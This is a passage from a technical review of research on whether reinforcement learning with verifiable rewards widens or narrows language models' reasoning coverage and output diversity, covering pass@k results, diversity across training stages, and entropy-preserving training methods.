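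Even careful readers may be lenient when they judge a model's reasoning. One of two base-model responses that the paper prints as examples of correct reasoning contains two arithmetic errors that cancel out. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, and goes on to reach the right answer, 73. The method is valid, so whether the reasoning counts as correct depends on whether every arithmetic step must be right.

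Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that much of the base model's lead comes from correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if both its answer and its chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. They compared DAPO-32B with its base model, using DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B to judge the reasoning. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead at every k (the number of responses sampled per problem) they tested, up to 1,024.

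The result depends on the judge, whose verdicts Wen and colleagues checked by hand for some responses. If the judge rejects sound but terse reasoning, it penalises a base model that skips steps. If it sometimes accepts flawed reasoning, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance rises with k. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through bad reasoning in 1% of attempts, and the judge accepts 5% of those responses. The model would have a 40% chance of being wrongly credited with a sound solution within 1,024 attempts.

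Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding only the answer can favour sound reasoning. Let s be the share of responses with sound reasoning, α the chance that such a response gives the right answer, and β the same chance for flawed reasoning. If σ is the spread of rewards and groups are large, the average GRPO advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − s)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −s(α − β) / σ

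As long as α exceeds β, the average is positive for sound reasoning and negative for flawed reasoning. With s = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the averages are +0.97 and −0.24. But a flawed response with the right answer still gets +1.18, the same as a sound response with the right answer. If a shortcut gives the right answer more reliably than proper reasoning, training will reinforce the shortcut. The theorem also doesn't apply to problems on which every rollout fails, where coverage is most at risk.

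*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that on some tasks, the trained model's answers depended little on its written reasoning, and training without any reasoning improved accuracy by a similar amount. A chain of thought can therefore look sound even if it didn't produce the answer.

### Longer training and help from a teacher

Liu, Diao and colleagues also reply to Yue and colleagues in *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, arguing that Yue's runs were too short or too narrow. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL produced new reasoning patterns, and Liu's team suggested that earlier experiments had covered one subject and stopped before real exploration began. Wen and colleagues add that Liu's team acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

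*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes ProRL's recipe as more training steps, periodic resets of the reference model and a broad mix of tasks. The 450-step run in which coverage fell repeated one small set of problems and used neither resets nor a broad mix, so it doesn't refute ProRL. But ProRL changes several things at once, so its success wouldn't show that longer training alone widens coverage.

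Verma tested Qwen3-14B on 30 mathematics problems before and after 200 steps of RLVR. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points, but pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had missed. Verma concluded that "RL sharpens", meaning that it makes the model more reliable at what it could already do without expanding its abilities, and decided against a longer run.

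Pass@64 fell by one problem, from 20 solved to 19. A model that solves a problem once in 64 attempts on average will miss it in more than a third of sets of 64, so resampling alone could produce this change. Verma acknowledges that the sample is small and that the result is not evidence about the ProRL recipe. The result is reasonable evidence for one decision about compute, but weak evidence about RLVR in general.

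Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's responses, can extend what a model solves more clearly than reinforcement learning does. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and it had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k. This result shows that pass@k at large k can detect an expansion in what a model solves.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combine a little distillation with reinforcement learning. They sample each training problem 256 times to find those the model rarely or never solves. A teacher model writes solutions to a few problems near the limit of what the model can solve, and the model trains on them before ordinary GRPO. They repeat the process three times, with 20 to 43 teacher solutions per round. The solutions are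 meant to make success just likely enough for GRPO to reinforce it.

Across five models and three benchmarks, this curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases, a base model had failed to solve a problem, and the curriculum models solved 226 of these. The totals imply that the curriculum models also failed to solve 38 problems that their base models had solved.

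Several details make the size of the gain uncertain. Wen and colleagues trusted one of the starting models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge mathematical reasoning, yet here it solved only 15% of MATH500 on the first attempt. If responses were hitting a length limit, some of the gain could come from learning to finish them. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the benchmark percentages imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the problem counts give 86. The average for ordinary RLVR combines changes ranging from −18 to +24 points, and on Qwen3-8B ordinary RLVR beat the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks.

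The teacher solutions bring in information from another model, so a gain from them doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' claim about ordinary RLVR. The comparison also doesn't include a model trained only on the teacher solutions, so we can't tell how much the reinforcement learning added.

### Coverage that rises on some tasks and falls on others

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both outcomes with the same training data. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a fine-tuned Google model, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Each of the 200 steps used 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each. They then sampled 1,024 responses per test problem at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. The table gives results before and after training:

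| Benchmark | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@1,024 | Gemma pass@1 | Gemma pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7 → 46.0 | 100 → 97.5 | 39.0 → 38.6 | 97.0 → 97.5 |
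| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

Coverage fell in five of the six mathematics comparisons but rose substantially on BoxNet, a task in which a model plans moves to bring coloured boxes to their targets. Both base models rarely succeeded at BoxNet, and Cheng and colleagues note that ProRL also reported its main gains where coverage started low. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training raised BoxNet coverage further, to 67%, but lowered coverage on CodeContests to 60.5%.

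The changes on AIME are too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.5 for each year). On the 2024 problems, Qwen solved 27 before training and 25 after. The base model had solved one of the two lost problems in only three of 1,024 attempts, and the other in only one. On the 2025 problems, Qwen went from 23 to 25, but it solved one of the two additional problems only once.

GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so random guessing would find the right one within 16 attempts 99% of the time. The base model's perfect score at k = 1,024 is therefore not evidence of scientific knowledge. The trained model never chose the right option on five questions, which is evidence of narrowing but not of lost ability.

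Success rates on some individual problems changed far more than chance could explain. In one CodeContests problem, the program must compute the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and a correct program sorted the numbers first, which makes the sum quick to compute. After training on mathematics and programming together, all 1,024 programs ran out of time. On another problem, about switching on lamps, the same training raised the number of correct attempts from 0 to 74.

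The BoxNet results also show that coverage can grow while average accuracy falls. After training, Gemma gave 2,819 fewer correct responses on the 16 problems it solved both before and after training, and 1,011 more on the 14 problems it solved only after training. One of those 14 requires an intermediate move before the delivery, and Gemma's correct responses on it rose from 0 to 749.

### Fewer methods, including some unseen ones

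Cheng and colleagues also compared Qwen's solution methods before and after mathematics training. They took 16 responses from each version to each of 240 questions. One language model described the method in each response and grouped the descriptions without being told which version wrote which response. Another language model checked the descriptions and groups.

The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after (95% confidence interval for the decrease, 0.38 to 0.78). On one programming question, eight of the base model's 16 responses used binary search, six compared pairs with nested loops, and two used the numbers' sorted order in another way. All 16 of the trained model's responses used binary search.

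Of the trained model's 3,840 responses, 487 (12.7%) used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On a question about finding two text patterns close together, all 16 of the base model's responses compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search.

A method's absence from 16 base-model responses is weak evidence that the method is new. Suppose the base model uses one method 84% of the time and eight others 2% each. Sixteen responses would then contain 3.2 methods on average, close to the measured figure. In another 16 responses from the same model, about 11.6% would on average use a method absent from the first 16.

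Resampling alone could therefore account for most of the 12.7%, and a second set of base responses would show how much. But it can't explain every case. The base model didn't use binary search in any of its 16 responses, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 17%. At that rate, the trained model would be extremely unlikely to use it in 11 of 16 responses, as it did. Training must have made binary search much more common on that question, whether or not the base model could already use it.

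### Why reweighting can widen or shrink coverage

Cheng and colleagues explain these results with a model in which the policy chooses a method and then carries it out. Training on one problem changes the choice on another to the extent that the language model represents the two similarly. For method z on a new problem, the rule is

new weight of z = old probability of z × Π (probability of z on problem i after training / before training)^cᵢ

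The product runs over the training problems, and cᵢ measures how much problem i overlaps with the new one. If training made a method four times as likely on one problem, its weight on the new problem quadruples when the overlap is 1, doubles when it is 0.5, and stays the same when it is 0. Dividing each weight by the total gives the new probabilities.

After long training with a very small KL penalty, only the methods with the most support from related training problems remain, in their original proportions to one another. Suppose the base model chooses algebra 94.9% of the time on new problems, exhaustive search 5% and a symmetry argument 0.1%. If search and symmetry both work on the related training problems but algebra doesn't, the trained policy will choose search 98% of the time and symmetry 2%.

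On a new problem that only symmetry can solve, the success rate rises from 0.1% to 2%, and pass@256 rises from 23% to 99%. On a new problem that only algebra can solve, the success rate falls from 94.9% to zero. Coverage therefore depends on which kind of problem is more common in the benchmark. Training added no new method in either case, so higher coverage doesn't prove that the model learned one.

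For policies that always execute a valid method correctly, a theorem gives conditions under which the base model outperforms the trained one. With 1,024 samples per problem, a problem with a per-sample success rate above 0.36% has less than a 2.5% chance of going unsolved, and one with a rate below 0.024% has less than a 25% chance of being solved. If training removes every valid method from at least 10% of the problems, and the base model's success rate was below 0.36% on at most 2.5% of all problems, the base model leads by more than 5 percentage points at that number of samples.

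The opposite result, in which the trained model leads, requires many problems that the base model almost never solves. If the base model's success rate is below 0.024% on at least 10% of the problems, and the trained model's rate is below 0.36% on at most 2.5% of them, the trained model leads by more than 2.5 percentage points. BoxNet resembles this case, since Qwen failed to solve two thirds of the BoxNet problems before training.

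The theory shows that reweighting could explain coverage changes in both directions, but not that it does. It assumes a fixed list of methods, so it can't represent the invention of a new one. It also assumes that the training problems don't overlap and that training continues to its limit, while the runs lasted 200 steps. The coverage theorem also leaves out better execution of a familiar method, which could raise coverage too.

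### Unsampled answers and impossible ones

A model that fails a problem 1,024 times may still be able to solve it. If those attempts are independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 0.29%. After 256 failures, the limit is about 1.2%. A problem can therefore count as unsolvable in one study and solvable in another that samples more.

Large changes still support strong conclusions despite this limit. Gemma's rise from 0 to 749 successes on one BoxNet problem implies that its success rate grew at least 250-fold. Qwen's fall from 375 to 0 on the CodeContests problem implies that its rate fell by a factor of at least 125. Neither calculation shows whether success was impossible when none was observed, but for anyone drawing an ordinary number of samples, the change is in practice a gain or loss of ability.

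Many gains from training are much smaller when the base model gets repeated attempts. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), for example, the trained model solved 29 GSM8K problems that the base model had failed, but the base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

The sampling settings can make a response impossible to sample. Suppose a solution can continue with either of two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. A temperature of 0.6 changes these to 91% and 9%, and a top-p of 0.95 keeps both. If training shifts the original probabilities to 87% and 13%, the same temperature gives 96% and 4%, and top-p discards the less likely token. No number of samples will then include that continuation, even though the policy still gives it a 13% chance.

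Yue and colleagues tested whether a higher temperature would restore the lost coverage. They raised the trained model's temperature until its token entropy matched the base model's at 0.6. On AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, this required a temperature of 0.9, at which top-p would keep the 13% continuation in the example. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so sharper sampling explains only part of the gap. This result also follows from Zhou's account, because a higher temperature can't recover a solution whose probability training has reduced to nearly zero.

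## Surveys of released models

Most of the comparisons so far isolate one reinforcement learning run. A released chatbot has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning as well, so if its answers are more alike than the pretrained model's, any of these stages could be the cause. Some researchers therefore sample from the checkpoints that developers publish after each stage. Others compare finished models with one another, or with people.

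### An early comparison in summarisation

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on summaries of Reddit posts and then trained it with PPO against a reward model. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from the model before RLHF and 16 after. Summaries of the same post were much more alike after RLHF, as measured by n-grams and by embedding distance. Scoring the summaries for contradictions between them showed no meaningful difference.

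They also measured how much summaries varied between posts, using one summary per post. RLHF lowered this figure too, though only slightly, which suggests a drift towards one style whatever the input. The reward model alone doesn't explain the drift. When the researchers sampled 16 summaries of each post from the fine-tuned model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, the chosen summaries varied across posts about as much as the fine-tuned model's ordinary summaries, or more.

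Two of the results fit the pattern less well. On general instructions, early tests showed no meaningful difference in diversity, perhaps because the measures suit short outputs. A stronger KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model reduced the variety of summaries for each post, although the formula for the ideal policy implies that it should preserve variety. Yue and colleagues similarly found that a small KL penalty lowered pass@128.

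The comparison starts from the fine-tuned model, so it can't show how much diversity supervised fine-tuning had already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, measured every step of a similar pipeline and reports that the supervised and reward-based steps had different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and of complete outputs.

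### Diversity after each training stage

Karouzos and colleagues carried out the most detailed survey of this kind, on 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a model family with 7 billion parameters whose developers publish the weights and training data for every stage. The checkpoints form three lines that share one pretrained model:

- **Think** models write out their reasoning before answering. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Preference tuning and a version of GRPO without a KL penalty followed.
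- **Instruct** models answer directly. Their supervised data came from a wider range of sources, and the same two kinds of stage followed.
- **RL-Zero** models, six in all, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

The researchers drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, covering summarisation, programming, reasoning, instructions, stories and contested questions. The table shows how much embedding distance each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the pretrained model's score, averaged over the tasks:

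| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for 5 of the 66 points lost in the Instruct line, and it made the answers slightly more varied in the Think line. Most of the difference between either finished model and the pretrained one therefore comes from other training stages, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

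GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems, is a large exception. The Instruct line's reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the pretrained model's diversity on it. Part of this fall reversed a gain from preference tuning, which had raised the embedding distance between responses from 0.105 to 0.141 before reinforcement learning cut it to 0.078. Fewer errors can't explain the fall, because accuracy rose only from 77% to 80% while the distance between correct responses dropped from 0.137 to 0.074. Reinforcement learning can therefore narrow correct answers sharply on a task close to its rewards, even when its average effect over 15 tasks is small.

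### Why the stages are hard to separate

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep early loss in the Think line to its data, which came from two teachers whose related training leads them to produce similar answers. They recommend drawing on more teachers. The checkpoints fit this explanation but can't establish it, because the Think data had fewer sources but also contained long written reasoning, and the two lines used different preference pairs. Some benchmarks also overlap with the training data. Passages in the Instruct line's supervised data matched 30% of the HumanEval test text, so memorised programs could account for some of the uniformity in its HumanEval answers.

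The starting points also differ. Supervised fine-tuning in the Instruct line began from the Think model, after that model's own supervised fine-tuning. The Think model then had 38% of the original diversity, and training on the Instruct data raised this to 62%. The −38 in the table is therefore a loss of 62 points followed by a gain of 24. Supervised fine-tuning produced both the largest average fall and the largest average rise in the survey.

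The order of the stages also affects the later figures, because each stage can only remove what the earlier ones left. Preference tuning removed 23 of the remaining 62 points (37%) in the Instruct line and 4 of the remaining 38 (11%) in the Think line. In a different order, the same methods might have accounted for quite different shares of the loss.

The RL-Zero models show the effect of applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, but most of them learned little, so little narrowing would be expected. They solved 50–61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the pretrained model, 80% for the finished Instruct model and 93% for Think. One RL-Zero model did improve greatly, from under 20% to 67% on HumanEval. The embedding distance between its programs rose slightly overall, from 0.41 to 0.44, but fell from 0.12 to 0.07 among the correct ones. The syntax-tree distance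 between correct programs barely changed, from 0.59 to 0.58.

Researchers cannot use the 13 checkpoints to separate the effects of data, method and stage order. They would need to apply one method to both sets of data and also rearrange the stages.

### Correct answers and majority voting

The scores of the two finished models imply that 60–71% of the narrowing in mathematics is real narrowing among correct answers, slightly more than the 57–64% that Karouzos and colleagues report. On GSM8K, the average distance between correct responses was 0.135 for the pretrained model, 0.074 for Instruct and 0.050 for Think.

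The results for programming were mixed. On HumanEval, the syntax-tree distance between correct programs was 0.59 for the pretrained model and 0.53 for Think, so most of the structural variety remained. On MBPP, the distance fell from 0.93 to 0.59. The two models were compared on somewhat different sets of problems, because a problem counts only if the model solved it at least twice.

Karouzos and colleagues argue that the narrowing makes repeated sampling less useful. In majority voting, a program samples several responses and returns the most common final answer. With 16 responses, voting raised GSM8K accuracy by 24 percentage points for the pretrained model and by 22–26 for the RL-Zero models, but by 0.4 for the Think model.

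That contrast is weaker evidence of lost methods than it appears. Think already solved 93% of the problems on one attempt, so voting could correct few errors. The gain from voting also depends on how consistent a model's final answers are, not directly on how many methods it uses. For example, two models might each use a single method and average 60% on one attempt. If the first is right 60% of the time on every problem and its errors are scattered, voting takes it close to 100%. If the second is always right on 60% of the problems and always wrong on the rest, it gains nothing from voting.

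Comparing models with equal accuracy avoids part of this difficulty. On algebra problems, the RL-Zero mathematics model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both scored about 49%. Voting added 15 points to the RL-Zero model's score and 7 to the Think model's. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were also twice as varied as the Think model's. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's accuracy because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

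### Answers without visible reasoning

The Think models might give uniform answers because they reason before answering. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section to make the model answer at once. The table compares embedding distances for five tasks. Quality means accuracy for GSM8K and HumanEval. For the other tasks, it means the share of comparisons in which a judging model preferred Think's output. Stories were compared with the pretrained model's stories, and outputs in the last two rows with reference summaries.

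| Task | Pretrained | Think | Think without reasoning | Quality with → without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 | 93% → 75% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.117 | 0.060 | 88% → 56% |
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 | 97% → 93% |
| Reddit summaries | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% → 13% |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% → 50% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that suppressing the reasoning restores no diversity, and that the narrowing therefore lies in the weights. Their scores support this for mathematics and programming, but not for summarisation, where the embedding distance at least doubled and came most of the way back to the pretrained level. The quality of the summaries also fell steeply, so the recovered variety may be largely worse summaries.

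Because the scores cover only final answers, they also wouldn't reveal a Think model that reached the same short answer by several different arguments.

### Code, mathematics and format rewards

The RL-Zero models were trained on different rewards, and Karouzos and colleagues report that the kind of reward predicts how much diversity a model keeps. The model rewarded for passing programming tests kept 88% of the pretrained model's diversity, the mathematics model kept about 95%, and the model rewarded for following checkable format instructions kept 99%. The researchers suggest that a pass-or-fail test of a program leaves less room for variety than a format rule does.

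The order depends heavily on one task, CRUXEval, where a model predicts what a program will output. The format model's embedding distance on that task rose from 0.24 to 0.49. Without CRUXEval, the format model kept 93%, slightly less than the mathematics model.

The low figure for code also did not recur in a later version of the model. The developers trained later versions of the mathematics and code models for more steps. On the eight tasks outside reasoning and programming, both later versions kept about 94%, while the original code model had kept 85%. If code rewards had caused the narrowing, longer training on them should have made it worse. With only one or two models for each kind of reward, differences between individual runs could explain the whole ranking.

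### Similar answers to open-ended prompts

On the contested questions in the Olmo 3 survey, both finished models kept 22% of the pretrained model's diversity, less than on any of the mathematics tasks. These questions have no single correct answer, so the narrowing here can't be a side effect of removing errors that a checker would catch.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 70 released models using 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as a request for a motto. Each model answered each request 50 times. In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average cosine similarity between responses was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between pairs of models. Two Qwen models once produced the same motto word for word.

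If models from different companies converge on the same answers, sampling noise during training is an unlikely cause, because it should push them in different directions. Shared training data would be a better explanation, and Jiang and colleagues suggest both that and contamination by text from other models. But their survey compares finished models rather than the stages of one model's training, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning contributed.

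Responses that express different ideas can also exceed the 0.8 threshold, because responses to one prompt share a topic, a vocabulary and often a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original survey exceeded the threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after accounting for this overlap.

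Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time and the responses appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They collected 750 new responses from 15 models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor (18.4%) or a pickpocket (16.4%), and many rarer comparisons also appeared. In responses that Jiang and colleagues supplied from 43 other models, the river's share was 90.2% and weaving's was 3.3%.

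The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but if anything the responses concentrated on a single metaphor more than it suggested. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, which makes it a favourable example for showing concentration. Neither study collected human responses to the same prompts, so neither shows whether people would be more original.

### Variety compared with people

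Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use human answers as the standard for how varied a model's answers should be. They measure the probability that two independent answers to the same question match, Σp², where p is the share of each answer. If people split 60% to 40% on a question, two of their answers match with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. If a model splits 90% to 10%, two of its answers match with probability 0.82. Dividing the model's probability by the human one gives 1.58. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied than people are, which they call over-dispersion.

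The study tested four small instruction-tuned models, two Gemma and two Qwen, on questions from three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group, and the model had to give that group's answer. The median ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9 for three of the models, while the smaller Qwen model started close to the human level.

On programming problems, the researchers measured the similarity of syntax trees instead of looking for exact matches, and used people's successful submissions as the reference. Both Gemma models were again too uniform, but both Qwen models were too varied. Some of the extra variety may be mistakes, because the models' programs only had to be valid Python, while the human programs had all passed their tests.

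Fine-tuning on human answers moved the models towards the human level, whether they started above or below it. After about 3,000 survey examples, all 12 combinations of model and survey had a median ratio within 10% of 1. With less data, the ratio could move further from 1, and the smaller Qwen model's ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey before falling back. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two matching probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, so a divergence of 0.01 nats limits the gap to 0.1.

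These results strengthen the case that the data matter more than the method in supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning accompanied a 62% loss in the Think line, but it widened the answers of three models when the examples came from many people. A model with the right amount of variety can still have the wrong opinions. For example, a model that splits 40% to 60% where people split 60% to 40% still has a ratio of exactly 1.

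### Narrow defaults and lost steerability

Surveys usually give models a neutral prompt, so they measure default behavior. A user who wants a less obvious metaphor can ask for one, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably raised the measured diversity of responses. A narrow default would matter less if models could always produce the alternatives on request.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training can also damage that ability, using a controlled experiment rather than a survey of released models. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflected opposite sides of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained models to favour one side, then checked which side each model chose by default and whether it would choose the other when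 told to.

Supervised fine-tuning soon made GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 default to the favoured side on nearly every new question. With more training, the models also stopped following instructions to take the opposing side, even on subjects the training questions didn't cover. Preference tuning on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1 had the same two effects, and a weaker KL penalty made the models even less steerable. The RLHF runs computed the expected reward over the answer options exactly instead of sampling responses, so answers missed in sampling can't have caused the loss of steerability.

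In most failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Less often, it recognised the answer but chose the other one. The loss came later when models answered in their own words, and some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it.

Dierking and colleagues then briefly trained the most affected Llama models only to recognize which answer expressed a given view. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, and the models mostly kept their trained default. This quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had made the opposing view hard to reach but had not erased it. However, the recognition prompts closely resembled the steering prompts, so some of the improvement may come from practice on a similar task.

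## Trials of methods that preserve exploration

Remedies for narrowing change the update, the objective or the reward. To test one, researchers usually train the same starting model with and without it. Most then compare accuracy on a single attempt, which can improve without the model keeping more solution methods or solving a wider range of problems. Some also train only once per remedy, so a remedy can look best by chance.

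### More room for rare tokens

*DAPO* (2025) introduced Clip-Higher, which raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and keeps the lower limit at 0.2. With the usual symmetric ε of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 while the policy trains on one batch of rollouts, whereas a token at 0.9 never reaches its upper limit.

The rare token can then reach 0.0128. The difference is small for one batch, but it compounds. If every batch raised the token's probability to the limit, going from 0.01 to 0.1 would take 13 batches under the old limit and 10 under the new one.

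Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that if every token's probability stays within DAPO's limits, the entropy at a position can fall by at most 20% per batch and rise by at most 28%. Real runs don't always meet this condition, because clipping only restricts updates on tokens that the policy sampled, and changes to shared parameters can move other tokens' probabilities past the limits.

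*Scaling Up RL* (2025) also reports that Clip-Higher helped to retain entropy in prolonged training. Its effect on accuracy was small in a comparison by Cui and colleagues, summarised in *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for the training library verl. Over seven mathematics benchmarks, the simple average rose from 39.1% with GRPO to 39.8% with Clip-Higher for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 45.2% to 46.5% for Qwen2.5-32B. The larger model gained 14 points on AIME 2024 but lost 7 on MATH500. Clip-Higher may also allow fewer updates as training continues, since *DCPO* (2025) found that clipping cancels the update for a growing share of tokens during DAPO training.

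### Weaker updates for the most influential tokens

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both from Cui and colleagues, target the few tokens that lower entropy most according to the covariance law. Both methods score each token by subtracting the average from its log-probability and from its advantage, then multiplying the two results. Likely tokens in successful rollouts and unlikely tokens in failed ones score high. Clip-Cov cancels the update for a tiny share of high-scoring tokens, which Verma set at 2 in 10,000 for one agent. KL-Cov keeps the update but adds a KL penalty for high-scoring tokens. In Cui and colleagues' runs, KL-Cov kept entropy at more than ten times the level where GRPO's flattened out.

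Two other groups have since tested both methods: Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, and Yu and colleagues. The table shows the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, on each study's mathematics benchmarks. The baseline is GRPO, except in the third row, where it is Dr. GRPO.

| Tested by | Starting model | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
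|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | +2.7 | +2.0 |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | +5.5 | +6.4 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −1.2 | +0.3 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | +3.3 | −1.1 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | −3.1 | +4.0 |

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov both raised scores in their inventors' trial, but neither did so consistently in other trials. Even with the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, Clip-Cov gained 2.7 points in one study and lost 3.1 in another. KL-Cov's 4.0-point gain in the last row is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears, because the average gives small benchmarks as much weight as large ones. Compared with GRPO, KL-Cov solved nine more of the 100 AIME and AMC problems but 16 fewer of the 500 in MATH500.

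The Clip-Cov figure in the last row comes from step 3,600, shortly before the run's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2%. The same paper's results table gives 72.8% for step 3,600, so the two evaluations must have differed. Once nearly every rollout failed, the advantages were mostly zero. The covariance scores depend on the advantages, so Clip-Cov had almost nothing to act on. Yu and colleagues found that most updates around the drop had no reward signal and no tokens for Clip-Cov to cancel.

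None of the other five objectives failed this way at 7B, but each objective was run only once, so the cause could be Clip-Cov or chance. The failure does show that a method for slowing entropy loss may offer no protection once the reward signal is gone.

### Reweighted advantages

When Jin and colleagues trained on only positive or only negative advantages, accuracy suffered in both cases. A milder approach keeps both and adjusts their sizes. In REPO-R, a method from Petrenko and colleagues, rare tokens get more credit when a rollout succeeds and less blame when it fails. For a token with probability p and advantage A, the new advantage is

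A × (1 − ζ ln p) if A is positive

A × (1 + ζ ln p) if A is negative

At ζ = 0.05, the largest value allowed, a token with probability 0.01 goes from +1.73 to +2.13 in a correct rollout and from −0.58 to −0.45 in an incorrect one. A token with probability 0.9 changes by only about 0.5%. The program doubles ζ when entropy is below its starting level and halves it when entropy is above that level, and can make ζ negative if entropy stays too high. ADAPO, a related method based on DAPO, adjusts the upper clipping limit between 0.2 and 0.32 in response to entropy.

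Petrenko and colleagues tested these methods on two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The tests were AppWorld, in which an agent completes everyday tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps, and AIME, with responses limited to 4,096 tokens. The comparison included GSPO, which clips whole responses instead of single tokens, and RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group. RLOO made only one update per batch, so it needed no clipping. The table gives the average success rate over three runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

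| Method | AppWorld, 8B | AppWorld, 32B | AIME 2024, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46 ± 1% | 67 ± 3% | 51 ± 1% |
| GRPO with adaptive entropy bonus | 48 ± 3% | 71 ± 2% | – |
| REPO-R | 49 ± 1% | 73 ± 4% | 49 ± 2% |
| DAPO | 51 ± 3% | 73 ± 4% | 43 ± 1% |
| ADAPO | 53 ± 2% | 78 ± 2% | 46 ± 3% |
| GSPO | 56 ± 4% | 69 ± 1% | – |
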